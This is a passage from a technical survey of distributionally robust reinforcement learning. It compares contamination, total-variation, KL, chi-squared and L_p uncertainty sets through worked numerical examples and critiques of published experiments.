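Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, see the equivalence as an advantage because it lets them solve a harder problem with standard methods. Their agent must maximise reward while keeping other quantities, such as a measure of safety, above thresholds. The equivalence may fail when there are constraints. The worst kernel for the reward may differ from the worst kernel for a constraint, as Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that does well from the starting state may also do badly from one of the worst states, so the added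 terms can affect which policy is best. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming a "fail state", which the system never leaves and in which the reward and all the constrained quantities are zero. Every lowest value is then zero, so the added terms disappear and only the smaller discount factor remains.

### What the experiments measure

Wang and Zou tested robust Q-learning on three small benchmark problems. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with holes in it, in CartPole it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Taxi it picks up and delivers a passenger. The discount factors were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.8. During training but not testing, each action had a probability $p$ of sending the agent to a state drawn uniformly at random. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and the gap grew as $p$ and $R$ increased.

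The equivalence makes it hard to attribute this result to robustness. A jump to a random state also adds the same amount to the value of every action, so if jumps can occur in every state, ordinary Q-learning approaches a policy that is optimal for the test system with discount factor $\gamma(1-p)$. Robust Q-learning approaches one that is optimal for the same system with discount factor $\gamma(1-p)(1-R)$, which is further from the original $\gamma$. There is no general reason for robust Q-learning to do better in the long run.

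Part of the gain may come from the learning process, because estimates settle sooner when the horizon is short. The step size in FrozenLake was 0.8, which leaves the estimates very noisy. Another possible cause is that the equivalence is only approximate when episodes end with the agent falling into a hole. Ordinary Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ would help separate these explanations, but the comparison used the original discount factor.

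Wang and Zou also compared their method with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a second agent as an adversary. They let this adversary choose the next state with probability $R$, so both methods addressed the same robust problem. In the Taxi test, where the system moved to the worst state with probability $p$, robust Q-learning achieved higher reward and its results varied less. This is evidence that it solves the contamination problem more reliably than RARL, but not that the contamination set is a good choice.

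Wang and Zou tested the robust policy gradient method on Taxi and on randomly generated MDPs called Garnet problems, with either 12 states and 6 actions or 20 states and 10 actions. They scored each policy by its worst-case value over the same contamination set used in training. The robust and non-robust methods performed equally at $R = 0$, and the robust method did much better at positive values of $R$.

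The Garnet results provide little evidence about how the methods handle uncertain transitions, because of how the rewards were set. The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in any other state, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always takes the rewarded action receives 1 at every step under every possible kernel, so it is optimal for both methods and for every $R$. The gap between the curves must therefore reflect how far each method had progressed towards this policy.

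Zhang and colleagues tested the smaller discount factor in a simulated car race with limits on driving slowly and on driving near the edge of the track. They trained policies with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to radii of 0, 0.026 and 0.053. They then changed the car's engine power, inertia, braking or steering and scored all the policies with a discount factor of 0.95. The policies trained with smaller discount factors satisfied the constraints under more of these changes, and they also earned more reward under some changes in steering. The results are averages over three random seeds on one task, but they show that a shorter horizon can help when the physics of a system changes. Whether it helps elsewhere depends on the task, as the servicing example shows.

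### Letting the radius vary

One way to make the set sensitive to particular dangers is to give each state-action pair its own radius $R(s,a)$. The general definition in Zhang and colleagues allows this, although their contamination result uses a single radius. The backup for an action becomes

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\big(1-R(s,a)\big)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') + \gamma R(s,a)\min_x V(x).$$

The worst state is still the same for every action, but the probability of reaching it now differs. In the test decision, if the planner trusts the model of action A more and sets A's radius to 0.01 but leaves B's at 0.1, A is worth 7.92 and B 7.29, so the planner chooses A. In the servicing example, a radius of 0.02 for a serviced machine and 0.1 for an unserviced one gives values of 8.70 and 5.33, and the robust policy is again to service the machine.

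The calculation is no harder than before, and each update still needs only one observed transition. But the planner must now supply a radius for every state-action pair. One natural option is to base the radius on the amount of data, making it larger for actions that rarely appear in the records.

### Restricting jumps to neighbouring states

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose an "adjacent" contamination set, which keeps a single radius but lets the adversary move the system only to neighbours of the current state. They argue that wind may push a drone to a nearby position but cannot move it across the state space in one step. A neighbour is any state that at least one action can reach from the current state under the nominal kernel. If $N(s)$ is the set of neighbours, the last term of the backup becomes $\gamma R \min_{x \in N(s)} V(x)$, which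 is lower near dangerous states than far from them.

Suppose a walker at a fork can take a short path along a cliff or a longer path inland. The cliff path has one intermediate state, from which one action leads to the goal and another leads over the edge. The inland path has two intermediate states, each leading only to the next state on the path. The goal is worth 10, a fall is worth 0, and there are no other rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R = 0.1$, the first state on each path has these values:

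| Model | Cliff path | Inland path | Choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel | 9.50 | 9.03 | Cliff |
| Contamination set | 8.55 | 7.31 | Cliff |
| Adjacent contamination set | 8.55 | 9.03 | Inland |

The walker can fall from either path under ordinary contamination, so the longer inland path only gives it more chances to fall. That path is safe under adjacent contamination.

The neighbours depend on the state and not on the chosen action, so the last term is still the same for all actions within a state. It changes behaviour by lowering the value of states near danger, which affects earlier decisions. If A and B in the test decision are the two actions of one state, the states with values 16.2, 8 and 0 are all its neighbours, and B again wins by 7.29 to 7.2. Restricting jumps further, to states that the chosen action can reach, would leave A at 8 and reverse the ranking.

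Hwang and Hong tested their method on CliffWalking, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal on the far side of a cliff, with $\gamma = 0.99$. They trained the agent without disturbances, then replaced some of its actions with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning learned to walk right beside the cliff, while their method learned a path further away. Robust Q-learning with the usual contamination set failed to learn the safe path, which they attribute to its overestimating the danger everywhere. The failure may have a more basic reason, since using this set is equivalent to lowering the discount factor. Each step has the same penalty and the nominal moves are certain, so the shortest path is optimal at every discount factor, and no $R$ below 1 would make the agent avoid the edge.

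In this first version of the method, the agent records the neighbours it observes for each state, which takes too much memory in large problems. Hwang and Hong therefore add a second, "pessimistic" agent that learns to incur as much cost as possible. This second agent acts from the same state as the main agent, and the method uses the state it reaches in place of the worst neighbour. This resembles training against an adversary who sometimes replaces the main agent's action.

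They combined the idea with two deep reinforcement learning methods, DQN and DDPG, and the combined versions got higher rewards than the originals in some tests with altered actions or physical parameters. Training the second, pessimistic agent made DDPG take between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long on three simulated walking and running tasks. An untrained pessimistic agent that picked a neighbouring state at random did about as well as the trained one. Much of the benefit in those tasks may therefore come from exposure to nearby states rather than from finding the worst one.

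Hwang and Hong defend the restriction by arguing that transitions impossible in a well-designed simulator are probably impossible in reality too. If they are wrong, a larger radius does not help, because the set still excludes the dangerous transitions, as with the breakdown that the machine's owner had never seen.

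## Total-variation balls, which limit how much probability can move

A contamination set lets the adversary replace a fraction $R$ of the nominal distribution, which takes the same share of probability from every next state. A total-variation (TV) ball also limits how much probability moves, but lets the adversary choose where it comes from. TV distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between a distribution $P$ and the nominal distribution $\hat P$. Because of the half, the radius $\rho$ is the largest amount of probability that can move. For example, moving 0.1 from one state to another changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, so the absolute differences add up to 0.2 and the TV distance is 0.1. Some papers leave out the half and give the radius as an $L_1$ distance. Their radius of 0.2 describes the same ball as a radius of 0.1 here, so comparing results across papers requires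 checking which definition each one uses.

### The worst case for one action

To find the worst distribution in the ball, the adversary takes probability from the next state with the highest value, then from the second highest, and so on until it has taken $\rho$ in total. It moves all of this probability to the state with the lowest value, even if the action could not reach that state before. No other distribution in the ball has a lower expected value. Moving an amount $\varepsilon$ from state $x$ to state $y$ lowers the expected value by $\varepsilon(V(x)-V(y))$, which is largest when $x$ is the best state with any probability left and $y$ is the worst state.

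Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.06, 0.54 and 0.40. Its nominal value is 3.3. With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary moves all 0.06 from the first state and 0.04 from the second to the state worth 0, and the value falls to $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$.

The probability that stays in place belongs to the worst $1-\rho$ of the nominal outcomes. If $L(V)$ is the average value over this lower part, the worst case is

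$$(1-\rho)\,L(V) + \rho \min_x V(x).$$

In the example, $L(V)$ is about 2.78, and $0.9 \times 2.78 \approx 2.5$. Investors call this same lower average conditional value at risk and use it to measure risk.

There is also a formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give this "dual" form as

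$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\min\{V(s'),\eta\} - \rho\big(\eta - \min_x V(x)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ ranges from the lowest state value to the highest. To see why it works, cap every value at $\eta$. Capping can only lower an expectation, and the capped values span a range of at most $\eta - \min_x V(x)$, so moving $\rho$ of probability costs at most $\rho$ times that range. Every $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the value at which the adversary stops taking probability. In the example that value is 5, and the formula gives $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ again.

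### The cost of a backup

Solving the minimisation in each backup directly means searching over distributions on all the states. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the dual to reduce it to a one-dimensional problem for each state-action pair. If the number of states is finite, sorting the states by value is enough to solve this problem. All the pairs share the same state values, so each round of backups needs only one sort, followed by one pass through the next states for each pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a non-robust round takes about 10 million multiplications, and the sort adds roughly 10,000 comparisons.

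Learning from single transitions is harder with a TV ball than with a contamination set. One observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the contamination backup because that backup is linear in the nominal distribution. The TV backup is nonlinear because the best $\eta$ depends on the whole distribution, so putting a TV ball around each observed next state and averaging the results can give the wrong value. For example, action B in the test decision leads to 16.2 or 0 with equal probability. With a radius of 0.1, the estimate is 14.58 after the first outcome and 0 after the second. These average to 7.29, which is the contamination value rather than the TV value.

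Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, avoid this by learning $\eta$ as a function of the state and action. Their method, robust fitted Q-iteration, alternates between two fits to a fixed set of recorded transitions. The first finds the function $\eta$ that optimizes the dual formula's average over the data, and the second uses that function to update the estimated action values.

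### The test decision

With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary moves 0.1 of action A's probability from the state with value 8 to the state with value 0, so A is worth $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. For action B, it lowers the probability of the state with value 16.2 from 0.5 to 0.4, so B is worth $0.4 \times 16.2 = 6.48$. The choice changes to A, as it does at any radius above about 0.012.

Under contamination, B kept its lead by 7.29 to 7.2. If an action has nominal expected value $m$, the best fraction $\rho$ of its outcomes has average value $U$, and the worst state has value $V_{\min}$, then the action's contamination value is $m - R(m - V_{\min})$ and its TV value is $m - \rho(U - V_{\min})$. All actions share $V_{\min}$, so contamination ranks actions with the same immediate reward by $m$ alone. The TV ball also lowers an action's rank if its average depends on its luckiest outcomes.

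This penalty falls mainly on rare good outcomes. An action with a 5% chance of 160 and otherwise 0 has a nominal value of 8. It is worth 7.2 under contamination, the same as A, but 0 under the TV ball, because the adversary can remove the entire 5% chance of 160. An action with a 5% chance of 0 that otherwise leads to a state worth 8.42 also has a nominal value of 8, but the TV ball lowers it only to 7.16, slightly below A.

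Over many steps, a TV ball with a single radius shortens the planning horizon, as contamination does, because the worst-state term is again the same for every action. The TV policy matches that of a planner who discounts by $\gamma(1-\rho)$ and counts only the worst $1-\rho$ of the outcomes at each step. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove a version of this for problems in which the lowest value is zero. They describe the average over those worst outcomes as a worst case over a second uncertainty set, whose members raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$.

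The TV ball can also make an agent careless because it shortens the horizon. In the servicing example, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a radius of 0.1, a serviced machine is worth 4.14 and an unserviced one 5.19, so the robust policy is still to stop servicing. The policy changes at a radius of about 0.022, compared with 0.021 for contamination. These thresholds are close because taking account of luck makes very little difference when the chance of a breakdown is only 5%.

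### Contamination sets lie inside TV balls

Every member of a contamination set with radius $R$ has the form $P = (1-R)\hat P + RD$ for some distribution $D$. Subtracting $\hat P$ gives $P - \hat P = R(D - \hat P)$, so the TV distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ is $R$ times the distance between $D$ and $\hat P$. TV distance is at most 1, so $P$ is within $R$ of $\hat P$. The contamination set therefore lies inside the TV ball of the same radius.

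An adversary with more distributions to choose from can do at least as much damage, so the TV ball is the more conservative set in the usual sense of the word, as action B's lower value under it shows. Wang and Zou state the inclusion correctly in a remark in their 2021 paper, but conclude the opposite, that the TV set is "less conservative" than theirs.

A contamination set may need a radius much larger than $\rho$ to contain the whole TV ball. Every distribution in a contamination set of radius $R$ keeps at least a fraction $1-R$ of each nominal probability, while the TV adversary can remove $\rho$ from a single state. If $p$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, the set therefore needs $R = \rho/p$, or $R = 1$ if $p$ is less than $\rho$. For B, the required radius is 0.2, and contamination with that radius also gives 6.48.

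The two sets coincide when the nominal transition is certain, as it is for A, because the adversary then has only one state to take probability from. If all of a system's nominal transitions are certain, a TV ball with the same radius for every state and action is therefore a contamination set, and it affects the policy only by reducing the discount factor. In CliffWalking, for example, no TV radius below 1 would move the agent away from the edge.

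Panaganti and colleagues tested robust fitted Q-iteration, a TV method, on CartPole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After training, they changed the strength of the force that moves the cart, replaced some actions with random ones, or changed the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint. Averaged over 20 runs, the robust method kept more of its reward than ordinary fitted Q-iteration. Compared with a "soft-robust" method, which trains on several models, it did about as well on CartPole and better on Hopper.

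However, the standard simulators for both tasks are deterministic after the starting state. On their data, the exact TV backup with a lowest value of zero is the ordinary backup with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. Running ordinary fitted Q-iteration with that discount factor would show how much of the improvement comes from a shorter horizon and how much from learning $\eta$.

### States that neither action can reach

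We can add a fourth state to the test decision, with value −20, that neither action can reach under the nominal kernel. The TV adversary then sends its 0.1 of probability there instead of to the state with value 0. A's worst-case value falls from 7.2 to $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 20 = 5.2$, and B's falls from 6.48 to 4.48.

Both actions lose 2, so A still ranks higher. But the new state matters if the agent has an option that the adversary can't affect. Suppose the agent could instead stop and collect 6 for certain. Adding the fourth state would make it switch from A to stopping, so its choice depends on the value of a state that may have no connection to either action. The same happens under contamination, where A is again worth 5.2 and B is worth 5.29.

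Some papers use a version of the TV ball that avoids this. Lu and colleagues note that earlier work often defined the TV distance through the ratios $P(s')/\hat P(s')$, which implicitly requires $P$ to give no probability to states outside the support of $\hat P$. They prove that the dual formula also holds without this restriction. The formula describes the unrestricted ball because its minimum is over all states. For the restricted ball, the minimum should cover only the support, and A would stay at 8.

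### Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared balls

Two other common sets exclude new next states by construction. They limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the chi-squared divergence from the nominal distribution:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')} \le \rho \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{s'} \frac{\big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)^2}{\hat P(s')} \le \rho.$$

Both divergences are infinite if $P$ gives any probability to a state where $\hat P$ gives none. However large the radius, the adversary can only reweight transitions that the nominal kernel already allows. (Swapping $P$ and $\hat P$ in the KL formula would reverse this, allowing new states but not the complete removal of old ones.)

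The radii are on different scales, so the table below uses the values that let the adversary move exactly 0.1 of B's probability. These are about 0.020 for KL and 0.04 for chi-squared.

| Set | A | B | A, with the −20 state | B, with the −20 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel only | 8 | 8.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Contamination, $R = 0.1$ | 7.2 | 7.29 | 5.2 | 5.29 |
| TV ball, $\rho = 0.1$ | 7.2 | 6.48 | 5.2 | 4.48 |
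| KL or chi-squared ball | 8 | 6.48 | 8 | 6.48 |

A's nominal transition is certain, so its KL and chi-squared balls contain only the nominal distribution, and A is worth 8 at every radius. Using these balls therefore means assuming that a transition with probability 1 in the model is also certain in reality. The owner of the machine that had never broken down would sell it under a large enough TV ball, but not under any KL or chi-squared ball.

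The argument for allowing new states is strongest when the nominal kernel comes from counts, because the records may have missed a possible transition, as with the machine's breakdown. A simulator can also lack an event that nobody thought to include.

On the other hand, some transitions really are impossible, as in Hwang and Hong's drone example, and a guarantee that allows for them may be too low to be useful. Excluding new states also makes it possible in principle to learn from experience, because every transition in the worst case sometimes occurs in training. This is why Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) need an extra assumption for TV balls but not for KL balls in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*.

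A planner who can list the conceivable next states can choose a set between the KL and TV balls. The planner can restrict the TV ball to the listed states, or give each of them a small nominal probability before drawing a KL ball. If A has a nominal probability of 0.001 of reaching the −20 state, a KL radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise this to about 0.0125. A is then worth 7.65, between the 8 of the original KL ball and the 5.2 of the TV ball. But the result depends on the small probability, which may be hard to estimate from the data.

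### Support shift and fail states

"Support shift" occurs when the worst kernel leads to states that the nominal kernel never reaches. It is particularly difficult for an agent that learns only by acting in the training environment. Lu and colleagues demonstrate this with an example that has three time steps and two states, here called Good and Bad. The agent starts in Good and earns 1 for each step it spends there. Under the nominal kernel it never leaves Good, so it cannot find out which of the two actions in Bad is more likely to lead back.

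The TV adversary sends the agent from Good to Bad with probability $\rho$, so the choice of action in Bad affects the robust value. If the two actions return to Good with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and $\rho = 0.1$, choosing the wrong one in the second step lowers the robust value by $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ per episode. The training data look the same whichever action is better, so more episodes do not help. Even with a tiny nominal probability of reaching Bad, the agent may need an impractical number of episodes to learn anything about the actions there. A generative model solves this problem because the learner can request transitions from Bad directly.

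The usual remedy is to assume a fail state, as Zhang and colleagues did with contamination sets. Panaganti and colleagues had introduced this assumption for a different reason. The TV backup needs the lowest value over all states, which is impractical to find when there are too many states to list. If no reward is negative, that value is zero whenever there is a fail state, such as one in which a robot has collapsed and cannot get up. The rest of the backup depends only on transitions that occur under the nominal kernel.

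The assumption also removes the difficulty in the example above. If Bad were a fail state, both actions there would have zero value, so the agent would lose nothing by never learning about them. Lu and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough when rewards are non-negative, namely that there is some state from which no policy can guarantee any reward. A zero-reward state meets this condition if the probability of leaving it is at most $\rho$ under every action, because the adversary can then keep the agent there.

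Later work on multi-agent learning has kept the assumption. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) calls it mild and uses it to simplify both the contamination and the TV backup. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) relies on it for TV balls, and notes that the efficient learning results for these balls do not extend to KL or chi-squared balls.

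A fail state limits how much an impossible jump can lower the value, but it does not prevent the jump. In the original test decision, the state with value 0 could be a fail state, and the adversary would still lower A from 8 to 7.2 by sending the agent there. The assumption also rules out anything worse than failure, such as the state with value −20. This may be reasonable for a robot that can only fall over. If the robot can also injure someone, giving both outcomes a value of zero would make the agent indifferent between them.

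## L_p balls, which limit the size of the change in the probabilities

A total-variation ball limits how much probability moves in total, so one large change counts the same as many small ones with the same total. L_p balls let the planner choose how heavily large changes count. The change in the probability of next state $s'$ is $c(s') = P(s') - \hat P(s')$. These changes add up to zero because both distributions add up to 1. The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $P$ for which $\|c\|_p$, the L_p norm of these changes, is at most $\rho$.

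Three values of $p$ are common:

- **$p = 1$** adds up the absolute changes. An $L_1$ ball of radius $\rho$ is a TV ball of radius $\rho/2$.
- **$p = 2$** takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- **$p = \infty$** takes the largest single change.

Moving 0.1 of probability from one state to another has size 0.2 for $p=1$, 0.14 for $p=2$ and 0.1 for $p=\infty$. If the same 0.1 moves in ten parts of 0.01, each between a different pair of states, the sizes are 0.2, 0.045 and 0.01. With $p=1$, the planner guards equally against one large error and many small ones with the same total. With $p=\infty$, every probability has the same margin of error, and all of them can be wrong at once. A table of probabilities rounded to one decimal place has errors of this kind, with radius 0.05. The case $p=2$ lies between these and allows a larger total change the more evenly it is spread.

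For $p$ above 1, the ball also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states. In the test decision, action A leads to the state worth 8 with certainty. With $p=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can move 0.071 of this probability to the state worth 0, so A is worth 7.43. If the modeller splits the state worth 0 into ten states, each also worth 0, the adversary can move 0.095 by spreading it over all ten. A's value then falls to 7.24, although the problem hasn't changed. Splitting a state this way doesn't affect A's value under contamination sets or TV balls.

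Weights can adjust for such differences. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) multiply each change by a weight before taking the norm. If the weight is $1/\sqrt{\hat P(s')}$ and $p=2$, the squared norm is the chi-squared divergence. The rest of this section uses equal weights.

### The closed form

The worst case has a simple formula if the adversary can use any changes that sum to zero and have norm at most $\rho$. But this ignores the rule that probabilities cannot be negative, and ignoring it matters a great deal.

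The changes alter the expected value by $\sum_{s'} c(s')V(s')$. Since they add up to zero, subtracting a constant $w$ from every state value makes no difference to this sum. Hölder's inequality then limits how negative the sum can be:

$$\sum_{s'} c(s')\big(V(s')-w\big) \ \ge\ -\|c\|_p\,\|V-w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the one with exponent $p$. The inequality holds for every $w$, so the tightest limit comes from the $w$ that makes $\|V-w\|_q$ smallest. This smallest value measures the spread of the state values:

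$$\kappa_q(V) = \min_w \Big(\sum_{s'} |V(s')-w|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Some set of changes always reaches the limit, so the worst-case expected value is exactly

$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s')V(s') - \rho\,\kappa_q(V).$$

| $p$ | $q$ | Best $w$ | Spread $\kappa_q(V)$ | Spread in the test decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | Midpoint of the highest and lowest values | Half the range | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2 | Mean | Square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean | 11.46 |
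| ∞ | 1 | Median | Sum of absolute deviations from the median | 16.2 |

The mean and median here count every state once, however likely or unlikely the agent is to reach it. The spread is therefore the same for every action. For an sa-rectangular set with radius $\rho(s,a)$, *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives the backup

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') - \gamma\,\rho(s,a)\,\kappa_q(V)\Big\}.$$

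Each round of value iteration needs to calculate the spread only once. When $p$ is not 1, 2 or infinity, the best $w$ has no simple formula, but a binary search finds it.

The formula also allows learning from single transitions, as with contamination sets. After a transition to $s'$, an unbiased estimate of the worst-case next value is $V(s') - \rho(s,a)\kappa_q(V)$. The penalty depends on the current table of values but not on the nominal kernel.

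### Robustness as regularisation

In statistics, regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the quantity being maximised, usually to make the solution less sensitive to noise in the data. The backup above has this form, since it is the ordinary backup for the nominal kernel minus a penalty on differences between the state values. An error in the transition probabilities does harm only if it makes the agent more likely to reach a worse state, so the penalty would be zero if all states had the same value.

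*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the link between robustness and regularisation was well established in statistical learning theory, but much less so in reinforcement learning. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, began with the case where only the rewards are uncertain. If the vector of rewards for the actions in a state can change by at most $\alpha$ in $L_2$ norm, the regularisation penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|_2$, where $\pi_s$ lists the probabilities of choosing each action. This norm is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for an even choice between two actions, so the penalty favours randomising.

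Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for randomness, usually the entropy of the policy. Derman and colleagues show that this bonus also corresponds to a set of possible rewards, but the set changes with the policy, so it doesn't describe a fixed belief about what the rewards might be.

When the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty depends on both the policy and the state values, which is why the title calls these problems "twice regularized". Derman and colleagues use the plain norm $\|V\|$ instead of the spread, because their set does not require the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes the penalty depend on the overall level of the values. Suppose every state in the test decision were worth 100 more. Action A would have a nominal value of 108, and with $p=2$ and $\rho=0.1$ the penalty would be 18.8. A would then be worth 89.2, which is less than the worst state's value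 of 100. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which replaces the norm with the spread and makes A worth 106.85.

### The worst kernel

The changes that reach the limit in Hölder's inequality have a simple pattern. For $p=2$, each probability changes in proportion to how far the state's value lies from the mean:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \hat P(s' \mid s,a) - \rho(s,a)\,u(s'), \qquad u(s') = \frac{V(s') - w}{\kappa_2(V)}.$$

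In the test decision, the adversary lowers the probability of the state worth 16.2 by 0.071 and raises that of the state worth 0 by 0.070. The state worth 8, which is very close to the mean, gains the remaining 0.001. For $p=1$, the adversary moves a probability of $\rho/2$ from the best state to the worst. For $p=\infty$, it lowers the probability of every state above the median by $\rho$ and raises that of every state below it by the same amount.

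The vector $u$ is the same for every state and action, and only the radius multiplying it varies. The matrix of changes, with one row for each state-action pair, therefore has rank one, because every row is a multiple of $u$. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, 11,000 numbers describe all the changes, whereas a general worst kernel may need 10 million.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses this pattern to avoid repeating a long calculation. A policy gradient method needs to know how often the policy visits each state under the worst kernel. For the nominal kernel, the matrix $\hat D = (I-\gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state, where $\hat P^\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under policy $\pi$. If $b(s)$ is the average radius of the actions that the policy takes in state $s$, the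 matrix for the worst kernel is

$$D = \hat D - \gamma\,\frac{\hat D\,b\,u^{\top}\hat D}{1+\gamma\,u^{\top}\hat D\,b}.$$

The second term corrects the nominal visit counts, which avoids inverting a new matrix. This term is harder to estimate from experience because it involves visits from a "starting distribution" $u$ with negative entries, which an agent cannot simulate directly. The paper leaves open how to estimate the term without bias.

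### Running times

Derman and colleagues timed the regularised method on a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent looks for a goal. Evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds with the ordinary method, 0.02 seconds with the regularised method and 54.8 seconds with an optimisation solver that searched for the worst case at every backup. Finding the best policy with one version of policy iteration took 0.01, 0.03 and 118.6 seconds respectively.

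*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports similar comparisons on randomly generated problems. The table shows how much computation value iteration takes with sa-rectangular sets, as a multiple of what ordinary value iteration takes.

| States | Actions | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ | $p=10$ | $p=1$, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1,438 |
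| 30 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 6,616 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6,622 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 16,714 |

Computation takes longer for $p=10$ because of the binary search. When the actions in a state share one budget, linear programming is even slower. With 50 states, it takes 4.9 million times as long as ordinary value iteration.

The gap is smaller for policy gradients, but still large. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that, with 500 states, 50 actions and $p=1$, a robust update using the closed form took 1.3 times as long as an ordinary update, and one using linear programming took 925 times as long.

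These comparisons exaggerate the advantage of the closed form because they use general-purpose solvers as the baseline. For $p=1$, the sorting method for TV balls solves the exact problem, including the constraint that probabilities can't be negative, with little more computation than an ordinary update. Most of the gap in the last column therefore comes from using a general solver for a simple problem.

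### Negative probabilities

With $p=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the closed form subtracts $0.1 \times 11.46 = 1.15$ from the value of each action in the test decision. Action B is then worth 6.95 and action A 6.85, so B keeps its lead. But A never reaches the state worth 16.2, and the worst case for A lowers that state's probability by 0.071, from 0 to −0.071, which is not a valid probability.

If the adversary must use valid probabilities, its best option is to move 0.071 from the state worth 8 to the state worth 0, which leaves A worth 7.43. B has enough probability in the state worth 16.2 for the adversary to make the full change, so B's value stays at 6.95 and A is now the better choice.

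The papers that use the closed form assume that the radius is small enough to keep every probability valid, which severely restricts the radius. In a system with 100 states, the smallest of an action's transition probabilities is at most 0.01, so for $p=2$ the radius cannot be much more than 0.01. No positive radius is small enough if any transition has probability zero, as most do on a grid where the agent moves one square at a time.

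Derman and colleagues impose two upper limits on the radius. One is a minimum over pairs of vectors, and they call its interpretation unclear. This minimum equals the smallest nominal transition probability in the state, so it also rules out any positive radius when a transition is impossible.

Their other limit is $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\,|S|^{1/q})$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Below this limit, repeated backups are certain to converge even if some probabilities are negative. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 100 states, the limit is 0.053 for $p=1$, 0.0053 for $p=2$ and 0.0005 for $p=\infty$.

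*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* concedes that ignoring the constraint "may include absurd models" and make policies too conservative, but defends this as suitable for learning without a model. The closed form gives a safe lower bound because it lets the adversary choose from a larger set, but it can rank the actions wrongly, as it does with A and B.

Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep the constraint and obtain a formula with one more maximisation:

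$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\ \Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\big(V(s')-\mu(s')\big) - \rho\,\kappa_q(V-\mu)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu$ lowers the values of some states before the closed form is applied. Lowering a state's value reduces the nominal term only if the action can reach that state, but it can reduce the spread either way. For action A and $p=2$, the best $\mu$ lowers the value of the state worth 16.2 to 4. This leaves the nominal term unchanged, because A never reaches that state, and cuts the spread from 11.46 to 5.66. The formula gives $8 - 0.566 \approx 7.43$, as before.

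Clavier and colleagues reduce the search over markdowns to a search over two numbers for each state-action pair. Their backup shrinks errors by at least the factor $\gamma$ at any radius, so value iteration always converges. However, the amount subtracted now depends on the nominal distribution, so a single observed transition no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

Ho and colleagues give exact algorithms for sets in which the actions in a state share one budget. For each action, they find the smallest change that brings its expected value down to a given target. If the sum of these changes fits within the budget, the adversary can reach the target, and they search over targets to find the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic terms for the required accuracy, each round of backups takes $\log |S|$ times as much computation as an ordinary round for $p=1$ and $|S|$ times as much for $p=2$. Finding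 the exact worst-case probabilities with a shared budget therefore takes little extra computation for $p=1$, but could take much more for $p=2$ in a large system.

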